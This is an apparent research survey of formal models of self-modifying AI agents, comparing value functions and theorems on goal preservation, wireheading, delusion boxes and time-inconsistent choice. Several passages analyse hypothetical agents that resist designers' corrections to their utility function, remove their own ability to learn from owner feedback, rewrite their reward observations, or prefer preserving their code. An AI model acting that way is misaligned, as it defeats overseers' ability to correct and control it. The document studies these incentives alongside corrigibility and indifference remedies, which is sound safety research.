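V(past) = Σ ρ(next policy | past policies) × [γ u(past, next) + V(past, next)]

where the sum runs over the possible next policies. ρ is the probability of each one given all the policies so far, u is the utility of the sequence with the new policy added, and γ here is the weight given to that step. For the delivery robot, ρ would describe how its code and memory are likely to look tomorrow, given how they have looked up to now. The formula is the same whether the robot installed a patch, an engineer installed it, or a stray particle flipped a bit.

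The agent now consists only of its policy. Orseau and Ring suggest picturing a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, with several tapes. One tape holds the agent, and the machine uses it like any other working memory. The utility function appears in the formula above but does not have to be on the agent's tape. Even the symbol for the policy may be misleading after the first steps, since it may stand only for the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates.

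This is the most complete way of treating rewrites and other actions alike, but it leaves no actions to rank, only an initial program to choose. Orseau and Ring limit the length of that program to the number of bits that the programmers are prepared to write. Without this limit, the best initial program might be infinitely long. Afterwards the agent may grow or shrink as the environment allows. A robot in the middle of a decision would also have to deal with the fact that calculating what its actions will do changes the environment it is part of. Orseau and Ring do not give the agent a method for handling this. They rank whole programs by how well each would do and select the best one, whatever method it uses. That gives a designer with unlimited computing power a definition of the best program to write, but it does not give the robot a way to compare two patches.

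### A marked list of edits

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, return to separate actions and observations and make the rewrites few and explicit. They treat a policy as a table with one entry for each observation, and start from a fixed set of actions. They mark some of these actions as self-modifying and attach to each a list of the entries it changes. Because the list only annotates the action, the set of actions does not grow with the number of possible policies. They say they are not trying to fit every possible policy change into the set of actions, because that would cause a "recursive explosion".

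Demski and colleagues give each self-modifying action a double that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unchanged. In their example, a robot can alter its circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to. These doubles let them convert a policy that modifies itself into one that does not. Suppose the delivery robot's policy has one entry for arriving at the depot, "install the patch", and another for rain on the road afterwards, "drive at full speed". The patch changes the second entry to "drive slowly". The conversion replaces "install the patch" with "pretend to install the patch" and writes "drive slowly" directly into the entry for rain. It is repeated until no self-modifying actions remain, and the result is called the effective policy. Under this policy, the robot behaves outwardly as it would have with the patch, but it never rewrites itself.

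The procedure does not always give a single answer. If one entry in the table installs "in rain, drive slowly" and another installs "in rain, stop", the final entry for rain depends on which change one applies last. If an action at the north depot changes the entry for the south depot to a second self-modifying action, and that action changes the north entry back to the original action, the procedure never ends. Demski and colleagues exclude both cases by assuming that every policy has exactly one effective policy, which limits the decision problems they can describe.

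Their actions are also simpler than real edits. An action can set the robot's speed in rain to a particular value, but it cannot check the present policy first, so "drive more slowly than you do now" is not available. Every modification is certain to work, whereas in Orseau and Ring's model a patch can fail. Demski and colleagues acknowledge the second limitation and say they are not convinced that their approach is the best one. They expect that a real agent would edit its source code and work out from that which entries will change. Their approach gives them a precise way to compare a policy that modifies itself with one that behaves identically and does not, which they need for their proofs about when an agent has no wish to change.

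### Where the memory goes

These models store the agent's memory in different places. Hibbard gives the policy a complete and reliable history, as in AIXI, and so do Everitt and colleagues. Everitt and colleagues include past rewrites in that history, so a policy can respond to the agent's changes to itself. The programs in the two 2011 models also use the whole history, even in the version where the environment can overwrite the code. The 1997 learner stores what it has learned from experience as changed probabilities in its table.

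The policy in the 2012 model contains both memory and code, and anything that can alter one can alter the other. Demski and colleagues instead count memory as part of the observation. A robot that sees rain and remembers installing a patch has therefore made a different observation from one that sees rain and remembers nothing, and the policy can have a separate entry for each. The conversion to an effective policy relies on this, because the new entry for rain should apply only after the visit to the depot. Tampering with the robot's memory counts as a change to the agent in the 2012 model, whereas Demski and colleagues would describe it as an unchanged policy receiving a different observation.

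| Model | What the agent outputs | What may alter the agent | How the set of rewrites stays manageable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997) | One instruction at a time, which may edit the policy | Its own edits, and a fixed procedure that undoes them | A fixed repertoire of small edits |
| Orseau and Ring (2011) | An action and the next program | The agent; the environment can only read the code | The rewrites are programs |
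| Hibbard | An action and the next policy function | The agent | Any set of policies that includes the optimal one |
| Everitt and colleagues | A world action and a policy name, or a world action and a utility function | The agent | Only policies with names, or policies optimal for some utility function |
| Orseau and Ring (2012) | At first a candidate next policy; in the final model, nothing separate from the policy | The environment, which also runs the agent | A length limit on the initial program |
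| Demski and colleagues | An action from a fixed set, some of them marked as self-modifying | The agent's marked actions | A list of changed entries for each marked action |

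## What the agent must predict about its successor

An agent that can name its possible successors still has to put a value on each. In the standard model, the agent has only one utility function and one policy, so it is clear which function scores the future and which policy makes the later choices. Once an action can replace either of them, "maximise expected utility" has more than one meaning. The agent could predict its future by assuming that its present policy will make the later choices, or that its successor's policy will. It could also score that future with its present utility function or with its successor's.

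Fallenstein and Soares assume, with little discussion, that the successor's policy π′ makes the next choice and that the agent's present utility function evaluates every outcome. Everitt and colleagues worked out what happens under other assumptions. They argue that designers who neglect self-modification are likely to build, by accident, an agent that uses one of the faulty alternatives.

### Three value functions

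Suppose that the agent has policy π and utility function u, and that action a combines an outward move with a change to the agent, leaving a successor with policy π′ and utility function u′. Write V(h, π) for the value of carrying on from history h when π chooses the next action. With e again standing for the next observation and γ for the discount factor, the definitions are

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(hae) + γ V(hae, π)]

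Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γ V(hae, π)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(hae) + γ V(hae, π′)]

where each V applies the same rule again one step later. However far ahead they look, the ignorant and realistic agents score everything by the utility function they hold at the moment of decision. The hedonistic agent scores each step by whatever utility function it will have just after that step. Everitt and colleagues call it hedonistic because it wants to be able to judge, at every future moment, that things are going well.

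The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. An agent built on the standard model is typically ignorant in this sense, because its designers gave it no way to represent an action that affects the agent. Knowing about self-modification is not enough to correct this, since an agent could have an accurate model of its own hardware and still maximise the ignorant value function.

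For the ignorant and realistic agents, adopting a new utility function is only an indirect way of choosing a new policy, but for the hedonistic agent it also changes the utility assigned to future outcomes.

The theorems about these agents rest on an assumption called modification independence. It requires that the probabilities the agent assigns to observations and the utility it assigns to a history depend only on its outward actions and observations, not on how it has rewritten itself. A rewrite can then matter only through what the successor does.

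The delivery robot from earlier does not satisfy this assumption. Installing its wet-road program raised the probability of a failed start from 0.10 to 0.15, whatever the robot did afterwards. Fallenstein and Soares's equation covers this case, but the theorems below do not. Everitt and colleagues describe the assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals are secure enough that its observations can't depend on them.

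The assumption that self-modification has effects only through the successor's actions is least reasonable when others can look inside the agent. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider an artificial general intelligence whose utility function other agents can at least partly observe. Such an agent might want to change its utility function to cooperate, bargain or make promises more effectively, or to resist blackmail. The other agents respond to the change itself, not only to what the successor does.

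Modification independence also rules out a utility function that penalises rewriting. Everitt and colleagues regard this as an advantage because some rewrites are useful, such as one that produces the same behaviour with less computing time. It may be hard to write a penalty that exempts only the useful ones.

### The chess agent

The main example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types a move and receives a description of the board and a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether the move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function is the latest reward. The designers expect it to apply its intelligence to chess, but it notices a bug in the interface that lets it change its utility function to "always 1" by typing a certain command instead of a move.

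To compare the agents, suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and playing on earns 0.6 a step, for a total discounted value of 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6. Suppose also that the command takes effect from the next step and doesn't reduce the present step's reward. The successor will have no reason to play well, and its play will earn 0.1 a step by the old standard.

| Agent | Value of playing on | Value of the rewrite | Choice |
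|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 | Plays on |

The hedonistic agent scores every step as 1, including the present one, for the maximum total of 10. The ignorant agent expects its present policy to keep playing and scores the games by its present utility function, so the command seems to it to make no difference. The realistic agent expects to earn 0.6 on one more step, after which its successor will earn 0.1 on every step. The successor's play is worth 1 when valued from the next step, or 0.9 when discounted to the present.

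Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function, given how its successors would actually behave. By that measure, the rewrite has a value of 1.5. The hedonistic agent gets this value, and so does the ignorant agent if it breaks the tie in favor of rewriting.

The realistic agent does not cheat in this way, but it may cheat in others. Its utility function is still the reward it receives, so if a second bug let it make the chess program report a reward of 1 after every move, it would have every reason to exploit that bug. Everitt and colleagues use "wireheading" only for tampering in which the agent corrupts its observations or rewards and leaves its utility function alone, and their theorems do not cover it.

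### The theorems

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic row of the table. For any outward action, however foolish, the policy of always taking that action while setting the utility function to "always 1" has at least as high a hedonistic value as any other policy, after any history. The chess agent could therefore resign every game and still be optimal in this sense. Every future step scores 1, which is the maximum, so the total is 1/(1 − γ) and no policy can exceed it.

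The hedonistic agent's formula uses the present policy π where the successor's policy π′ ought to be, but Everitt and colleagues note that an equivalent result holds when this is corrected. An agent that foresees perfectly how badly its successor will play still makes the rewrite, because it judges that play by the successor's standard. They suggest that in the worst case the agent then cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores, and might be hard to stop. It might also be indifferent to being shut down, and they leave open when each outcome would occur.

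Theorem 15 compares two policies for an ignorant agent that are identical except that, after some history, they choose different successors. If the policies and the utility function are modification-independent, both policies have the same ignorant value. The agent calculates as if the same policy will make all later choices in both cases. Because that policy, the belief and the utility function don't depend on past rewrites, the two predicted futures are the same. An optimal policy for an ignorant agent may therefore include any rewrite, even one that damages its circuitry.

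Theorem 16 is the positive result. Let π₁ be a realistic agent's first policy and suppose that it is optimal. Let π_t be the policy in force at step t, after whatever rewrites have taken place by then, and let h be the history so far. Then

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

where Q₁ is the realistic value according to the first utility function. In words, whatever the agent has turned itself into by step t, its next action is as good by the original standard as the one the original policy would have chosen.

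The proof is by induction. The first policy acts optimally by assumption. Suppose the policy at some later step also acts optimally but picks a successor that would respond badly to one possible observation. Keeping π₁ as the successor would have been at least as good after every observation and strictly better after that one. The agent assigns every observation a probability above zero, so keeping π₁ would also have been strictly better on average. Choosing the flawed successor was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So each successor acts optimally and chooses another that does.

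The condition about probabilities matters because an agent certain that it would never see a particular observation would expect to lose nothing from a successor that malfunctioned on seeing it. If the observation instead has a probability of one in a hundred and the malfunction a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009. A perfect maximiser would reject the successor because of that loss, but an agent that chooses imperfectly might overlook it.

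The theorem holds only along the path the agent actually takes. A history contains both actions and observations, and although no observation is impossible, the agent can make a history unreachable by never taking one of its actions. If the chess agent always opens with its king's pawn, it values a successor that plays terribly in every game opened with the queen's pawn exactly as much as one that plays those games well. Everitt and colleagues point out that this should never affect what the agent does. It could matter if something outside the model, such as a fault in the interface, sent the wrong opening move and left the successor in a game it was never expected to play.

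They also concede that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well, since the realistic value function is also the measure of performance. The theorem further shows that this good behaviour passes from each successor to the next without anyone having to forbid rewrites.

Their proof that an optimal policy exists also shows that a rewrite is at best harmless in this model. For every policy that rewrites itself, another makes the same outward moves without rewriting, and under modification independence the two have the same value. (The effective policies of Demski and colleagues use the same idea.) So the best policy over outward moves, if it also chooses itself at every step, is an optimal policy that never changes. The delivery robot gained from its wet-road program only because its old program was not the best one available, whereas Theorem 16 assumes an agent that starts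 with the best.

### Ties, and Hibbard's earlier proof

Omohundro argued, without mathematics, that an agent has a reason to preserve its goal because the goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self is still working towards it. The theorems supply the conditions for this argument, which are that the agent has to foresee what its modifications will do and judge the result by its current utility function. The ignorant agent doesn't foresee the effects of its modifications, and the hedonistic agent doesn't judge them by its current utility function, so neither can be relied on to keep its goal.

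Hibbard proved one version of Omohundro's claim as Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent, π*, chooses the most valuable pair of action and next policy, and rewrites itself only for a strict improvement. He showed that π* chooses itself as the next policy after every history. Suppose some other policy π′ had a strictly higher value as the successor. Then π′ would have to do strictly better after at least one observation, by choosing a pair worth more than the one π* would choose. But π* by definition chooses the pair worth the most, so no such π′ exists.

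The proof also requires a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor write the agent's program. It does not cover agents whose preferences change with time. Hibbard notes that the result agrees with Schmidhuber's conclusion that a Gödel machine evaluates any rewrite of its utility function using its current one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) restates the proposition and concludes that the agent will not modify its utility function or its discount factor.

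Whether an agent modifies itself can depend on how it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues object that Hibbard has shown only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged, and that others may not. His statement is true even of ignorant agents. The ignorant chess agent values both options at 6, so it would play on if ties went to the present policy, even though it doesn't know that anything is at stake. Theorem 16 holds however the agent breaks ties. The agent may adopt a faster program, or one that prefers a different but equally good opening, but it will not adopt a worse one. This kind of result is more useful for safety than a proof that things can go right, because a designer wants to know that they can't go wrong.

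The rule about ties is also unreliable for physical agents. In the formal model, an agent can combine any outward move with any change to itself, including no change, so an ignorant agent always has a harmless option that looks equally good. A physical agent may be unable to choose the move and the change separately. For example, a Mars rover might save ten minutes by driving over rocks that will wreck its computer. To an ignorant rover, this shortcut looks strictly better than the long way round, so the rule about ties doesn't apply and the rover drives over the rocks.

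### The Simpleton Gambit

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring devised a harder test. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent is offered a larger reward than it could get in any other way, but only if it modifies itself so that it can only take some default action from then on. A utility-maximising agent accepts, because accepting has the highest utility.

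Suppose someone offers the chess agent a reward of 1 at every later step if it turns itself into a program that types the same move forever. Playing on is worth 6. Accepting is worth 0.6 for the present step and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for the rest, or 9.6 in all, so a realistic agent should accept. This is consistent with Theorem 16, which assumes modification independence. The offer violates that assumption because the reward depends on what the agent has done to its own code. Orseau and Ring make such offers possible by letting the environment read the code.

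The agent may be wrong about the offer, and a simpleton could not recover from the mistake. If the chess agent thinks the offer is genuine with probability p, and expects to earn nothing from it otherwise, accepting is worth 0.6 + 9p, which exceeds 6 when p is above 0.6. An agent that overestimates p could therefore destroy itself for nothing. The error would be in its beliefs, and a cautious rule about rewrites would be a rather indirect remedy.

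Orseau and Ring use the gambit to compare four agents with different utility functions and different ways of weighting the future. They define the same four agents in their companion paper, and the definitions indicate what would tempt each one.

The reinforcement-learning agent values the reward in its observations, up to a fixed number of steps ahead. An environment can reward a simpleton as easily as any other agent, so this agent should accept an offer to become one whenever the promised reward is more than it could earn by acting.

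The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 when its observations satisfy some goal. This can happen only once, and the utility halves with each step of delay. The agent should accept the offer if it would satisfy the goal sooner than the agent's own efforts would, because being a simpleton after that loses it no utility.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. A promise of endlessly monotonous observations should be enough to make it give up its program, provided that the prediction method in its utility function still counts afterward.

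The knowledge-seeking agent wants to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some distant date, so it prefers observations that it did not expect. It should be the hardest agent to tempt, because a simpleton can't run experiments. The offer would have to provide more information without experiments than the agent could discover for itself.

A related test in the companion paper separates the agents in a similar way, using a "delusion box", which is any device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Ring and Orseau argue that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box to show itself a constant reward of 1. If its average reward without the box is r, it will do so once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner. For r = 0.6, that threshold is about 0.71. The goal-seeking agent uses the box to show itself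 that it has reached its goal, and the prediction-seeking agent uses it to produce a sequence that is easy to predict. An optimal knowledge-seeking agent will not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the world outside the box from a sequence it has written itself.

They then also let the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent either keeps its original program or becomes a simpleton whose delusion box always outputs 0. With the original program, it sets the box to output 1. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, so its best policy matches that of an agent whose only aim is to preserve its code. This agent would refuse almost any rewrite and be of no use to its designers. An agent's refusal to modify itself is therefore poor evidence that it has a good goal.

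All of these agents value the future in the realistic way. Everitt and colleagues consider the value functions in both the 2011 work and Hibbard's paper equivalent to theirs. The agents respond differently because they want different things.

### What a realistic agent will resist

Everitt and colleagues measure performance with the first utility function, and so assume that it captures what the designers want. They list three cases in which it does not, or in which maximising it has unwelcome results.

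The most serious case is correction. Suppose the designers realise that they wanted the chess agent to play instructive games with beginners, and try to replace its utility function with one that rewards this. Under the original function, instructive games earn only 0.2 a step. A realistic agent therefore values accepting the correction at 0.6 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.4 and refusing it at 6. To prevent the change, it would give up anything worth less than the difference of 3.6, which equals six ordinary steps of play. The theorems concern changes that the agent makes to itself, but the agent can apply the same calculation to changes that others try to make.

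*The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the more general point that, to such an agent, the process that sets its goal and the people who specify and enforce that goal are parts of the environment it can influence. It also lists optimising the current reward function among the design conditions that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward process. An agent that judges the future by its present standard therefore has a reason both to leave its goal alone and to stop anyone else from changing it.

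The same reasoning applies to an agent that is supposed to learn its values. Suppose the delivery robot's owner is equally likely to want fast deliveries or quiet ones. Each preference has a matching utility function, which assigns 0.9 to a delivery in the preferred style and 0.3 to one in the other style. The robot starts with the function that rewards speed, and its designers have arranged for the owner's feedback to replace this function if the owner turns out to prefer quiet. By the robot's present function, tomorrow's delivery has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6 if the robot leaves this arrangement in place and 0.9 if it removes it. A realistic robot would therefore modify itself so that it no longer learns from the owner's feedback.

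Everitt and colleagues note that this result holds only if learning changes the utility function, which it doesn't have to do. Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that has a pool of possible utility functions and updates the probability of each based on what it observes. A robot of this kind could have a single fixed aim, to deliver in whichever style the owner prefers, and treat feedback as evidence about which style that is. Keeping its ability to learn is then worth 0.9, because it will find out which style the owner prefers and act on it. Removing that ability and always driving fast is worth 0.6. The figures are the same as before, but learning is now the better option.

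Finally, an agent that makes the best possible use of its beliefs may still explore too little and get stuck with a wrong model of the world. Designers can make it explore more, for example by having it sometimes act at random, or by Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs and acts as though it were true. These methods usually lower expected utility. If the chess agent made a random move one step in ten, and such moves earned 0.1, its average would fall from 0.6 to 0.55 a step and its total from 6 to 5.5. Removing the random moves from the next step onwards would raise the total to 0.55 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.95, so a realistic agent may remove them.

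Avoiding possible damage can have the same result without any rewrite. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes an agent's program for one step whenever the agent takes a certain action. An agent that values only its own survival will permanently stop taking that action once it thinks this environment is likely enough, so it would never find out if the environment later became harmless.

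### Whether to blame the rule or the goal

These cases give some support to the view that ranking rewrites by expected utility was a mistake. The ignorant chess agent assigns a value of 6 whether or not its designers correct it, so it has no motive to resist. It gains a motive only when it starts to predict that its successor will pursue something else, and Fallenstein and Soares's argument requires that prediction.

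Ignorance is a poor safeguard, though. The ignorant agent accepts the correction because it can't see that the correction matters, and it would accept damage to its circuits for the same reason. It might also stop accepting corrections if it became intelligent enough to learn what its modifications do. A hedonistic agent is no better. It would welcome the correction if it expected high utility under the new utility function, but it would prefer a function that always returns 1, and after adopting that function it would have a reason to stop anyone from changing it back.

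Work on goals that accept updates suggests that an agent can predict its successor correctly without resisting correction. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) defines a goal as a reward function together with a discount factor. The best policy for each goal takes into account that the agent will pursue the new goal once its goal changes, so these agents predict their successors as a realistic agent does. The paper then constructs goals that remove the instrumental reason to resist an update, by referring to the policy that would be best if updates sent through designated channels left the old goal in place. If the original goal was "basic", meaning that it placed no value of its own on which goal the agent has, the construction removes every reason to resist. The restriction to designated channels matters because an agent that accepted updates from anyone would be easy to hijack.

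Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studied agents that have a motive to interfere with how they acquire their values. He found that the problem has a full solution for agents that use probability distributions over utility functions, though no general agents of that type were known at the time. For agents that change their utility functions more freely, he adapted an earlier idea of his to make them indifferent to the change, so that they neither block nor encourage it. In the chess example, one could produce indifference by adding 3.6 to the agent's utility whenever it accepts the correction, which raises the value of accepting to 6. Armstrong notes that the indifference covers only updates the programmers have told the agent to accept. An indifferent agent also has no particular reason to keep the channel for corrections working, and might let it break down if maintaining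 it took any resources.

For correction and value learning, the problem is in the utility function. The agent ranks its options correctly by a standard that omits something the designers care about, and the same standard would also lead to bad choices that have nothing to do with rewriting. For example, a chess agent with the wrong goal would choose moves its designers don't want even before anyone tried to correct it.

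Exploration is different, because the utility function may be sound. If the agent's beliefs are accurate, its random moves are a waste and it is right to remove them. They are worth keeping only if its beliefs are wrong in a way it doesn't suspect. In that case, forbidding the agent to edit its exploration routine would help, as a protection against bad estimates of any kind.

The problem is still hard even if its source is the utility function. Designers who want an agent to accept correction have to write that into its goal before it starts, and Everitt and colleagues admit that safety against self-modification helps little if the original utility function is bad. A realistic agent protects its entire initial goal, so if the part about correction contains a mistake, the agent will have a reason to preserve that mistake too.

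## When an agent has reason to bind or replace its future self

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent that starts with the best policy gains nothing by rewriting itself. This result assumes that the agent will keep its current goals if left alone, and that nobody else responds to what kind of agent it is, which modification independence guarantees. If either assumption fails, a rewrite can have strictly higher expected utility even though the agent's present program makes no mistakes.

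### A task that always looks better tomorrow

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who makes the best possible plan for using a fixed stock of goods over some period and can reconsider it at any time. He found that the consumer generally won't keep to the plan, even if nothing unexpected happens. People tend to give a future pleasure less weight the further away it is. As time passes, the distances shrink and the weights change, so Monday's best plan may no longer be the best one on Tuesday.

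Suppose an agent counts today's utility at full value and utility on any later day at half value. It has a task that lowers its utility by 6 on the day it does the work and raises it by 10 the day after. Doing the task today is worth −6 + 5 = −1, doing it tomorrow is worth half of −6 + 10, which is 2, and never doing it is worth 0. The agent therefore plans to do the task tomorrow. But when tomorrow comes, the loss of 6 counts in full again, so the agent faces the same three values and puts the task off once more.

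Strotz called this the "mañana effect". It is what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) calls a dynamic choice problem, in which each choice in a series seems to serve one's concerns but the series as a whole does not. Setting a deadline wouldn't help this agent, because on the last day it would still be choosing between −1 and 0.

Discounting alone does not cause this trouble. If the agent halved payoffs again for every further period of delay, doing the task tomorrow would be worth 0.5 × (−6) + 0.25 × 10 = −0.5, so the agent would never plan to do it and would have no plan to break. Strotz proved that plans are sure to survive reconsideration only if the weight λ(t) on something t periods away falls by the same proportion in every period, so that λ(t) = k^t for some constant k. With such weights, the relative importance of 1957 and 1958 is the same in 1956 as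 in 1957, so a division of spending between the two years that looked best in 1956 still looks best a year later. The discount factor γ in the models of Hibbard and of Everitt and colleagues is such a constant, which is why their agents do not disagree with their later selves.

The agent with the unfinished task can gain by changing its later self. Today's self values having the task done tomorrow at 2, but it can foresee that the task will never get done. If it has one chance to bind tomorrow's self, at an immediate loss of c in value, its options are as follows.

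| Action today | What happens | Value to today's self |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | Cost today, payment tomorrow | −6 + 5 = −1 |
| Leave tomorrow's self alone | The task never gets done | 0 |
| Bind tomorrow's self | Cost tomorrow, payment the day after | 2 − c |

It should pay any price below 2.

An agent can bind its later self by removing that self's other options or by arranging a penalty. A fine of slightly more than 1 for leaving the task undone tomorrow would be enough. Tomorrow's self, knowing that its own successors will never do the task, would value doing it at −1 and delaying at slightly less than −1, so it would do the task and avoid the fine. If tomorrow's self still believed that it would do the task the day after, it would value delay at 2 before the fine, so the fine would have to exceed 3.

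An agent that can edit its own code can change how its successor weighs the future. A successor that multiplies payoffs by 0.9 for each period of delay values doing the task now at −6 + 9 = 3 and waiting one period at 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so it does the task now. Leaving the code alone doesn't preserve the agent's preferences in this case, because the instruction "count everything later than now at half value" applies to different dates each day. An agent that wants today's weights to govern tomorrow's choice has to change the instruction.

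Strotz saw the same behaviour in people who joined savings clubs with poor rates of return. He took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest. He was puzzled that people don't bind themselves more often. His explanation was that they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, so they will also give something up to keep their options open. Suppose there is a 0.4 chance that the task will turn out tomorrow to be worth nothing. A binding that forces the agent to do it anyway is worth 0.5 × (0.6 × 10 − 6) = 0. A rewrite that makes the successor do the task only if it still has value is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

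If the agent can buy the binding on any day, it may put off buying it just as it puts off the task. At a price of 1, buying today is worth 2 − 1 = 1, but buying tomorrow and doing the task the day after looks worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The agent should then buy today only if it expects that its future self won't buy tomorrow.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists and philosophers distinguish three ways of dealing with a later self that will disagree. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* compares them using Peter Hammond's 1976 example of someone deciding whether to try an addictive drug. The person would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop. Never taking it comes second, and becoming an addict comes last. But anyone who starts will become addicted, and an addict prefers continuing to stopping.

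A naive chooser assumes that any plan can be carried out and starts on the best one, so this person starts taking the drug intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated chooser predicts what the later self will do, rejects any plan that the later self won't carry out, and picks the best of the rest. Strotz called this "consistent planning", and here it means never taking the drug. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it even when the alternative later looks better, so this person takes the drug and stops in time. Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990).

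Sophistication alone doesn't always help. A naive agent with the unfinished task expects to do it tomorrow and never does, while a sophisticated agent knows it never will. Both get a utility of 0, and the sophisticated agent does better only if it can bind its successor. A resolute agent would do the task tomorrow without giving up any utility to bind its successor.

Resolute choice seems to give the best results, but it is hard to say what it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses what it would mean for an agent to choose against its own preferences in order to carry out an old plan. If the agent cares about honouring its commitments, that concern belongs among its present preferences, so it simply prefers to keep to the plan. Alternatively, the agent may not really be free to choose at the later point. McClennen was mainly concerned with agents whose attitudes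 to risk depart from expected-utility theory. According to the Encyclopedia, resolute choice makes no different recommendation for an agent whose desires themselves change.

For a machine, this puzzle depends on how its program chooses actions. Some programs recalculate the best action at every step, and others store a plan and execute it. An agent that foresees a conflict can check which kind its successor will be. If the successor will execute stored plans, it will carry out the plan "do the task tomorrow", so a sophisticated chooser can adopt that plan. If the successor will recalculate, the agent must rewrite it to make it execute the plan, and the rewrite may have drawbacks.

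Fallenstein and Soares's equation is a form of sophisticated choice, because it is based on what the successor will actually do. The naive chooser makes a mistake close to that of Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent. Strotz's and Hammond's choosers mostly take the later self's preferences as given and plan around them, whereas a self-modifying agent can also change those preferences.

In Hammond's example, taking the drug is a self-modification because it changes the person's utility function. Suppose stopping in time is worth 10, abstaining is worth 6 and addiction is worth 0. The sophisticated chooser abstains and gets 6. If a second self-modification, made when taking the drug, would prevent the addiction, the chooser should be willing to give up as much as 4 for it.

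Changing a successor's preferences also has an advantage over restraining it, because a restrained successor may still want to escape. In the encyclopedia's best-known example, Ulysses has himself tied to the mast so that he can sail past the sirens. He gets home, but he is somewhat humiliated and wants to break free while the song lasts. Likewise, the successor that faces a fine values doing the task at −1 and never doing it at 0, so it would give up as much as 1 to have the fine removed. A successor with constant discounting wants to do the task and has no reason to seek an escape.

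The ordinary-action view gives priority to today's preferences only because today's self makes the choice, which does not show that they are better than tomorrow's. Strotz compared a person over time to brothers who control an estate in turn, each with his own favourites, and thought that respecting "the consumer's" wishes had no clear meaning in such a case. A designer, or a person who relies on the agent, might reasonably side with tomorrow's preferences.

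### When others respond to what the agent would do

An agent with stable preferences can also have reason to rewrite itself if other people treat it differently because of how it is disposed to behave. In *Algorithm-dependent problems with self-modification*, a mother offers to pay for lunch if her child, who can edit its own mind, makes itself find meat repulsive. She can tell whether the child has done it. Although the reward depends on the rewrite itself, the child can easily decide by comparing a free lunch with a lifetime of meals without meat. In this example, it declines.

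The problem becomes much harder when the other party acts on a prediction. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. Suppose the prediction is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes.

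Evidential decision theory evaluates each act using probabilities conditional on the agent performing it. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected value of taking both is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an evidential agent takes one box.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that supporters of causal decision theory think agents should choose acts that cause good outcomes, rather than acts that are only evidence of them. The agent's choice can't change what is already in the box. If the probability that it contains the million is p, taking only that box has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more. Since this is true for every p, a causal agent takes both.

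Suppose that a causal agent learns about the problem a day before the predictor examines it, and can rewrite itself to take only one box. The predictor will examine the rewritten agent, so the rewrite causally affects what goes into the box. By the agent's own calculation, the rewrite raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. If the predictor has already examined the agent and set the box's contents, the same rewrite has no effect on the million and loses the agent $1,000, so the agent doesn't rewrite itself.

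### Predictions made before the rewrite

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows the same reversal with an agent that has to play against its own copy. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. The agent may rewrite itself at time 1. Someone copies it at time 2, each copy may rewrite itself at time 3, and they play at time 4 without communicating.

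At time 1, a causal agent sees that the copy will inherit any change it makes to itself. If it makes no change, both will defect and it will get 1. If it rewrites itself to cooperate, both will cooperate and it will get 2, so it makes the change. If it instead misses this chance and reconsiders at time 3, the copy is already a separate machine that it can't influence. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth more whatever p is, so the agent sees no reason to rewrite itself. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

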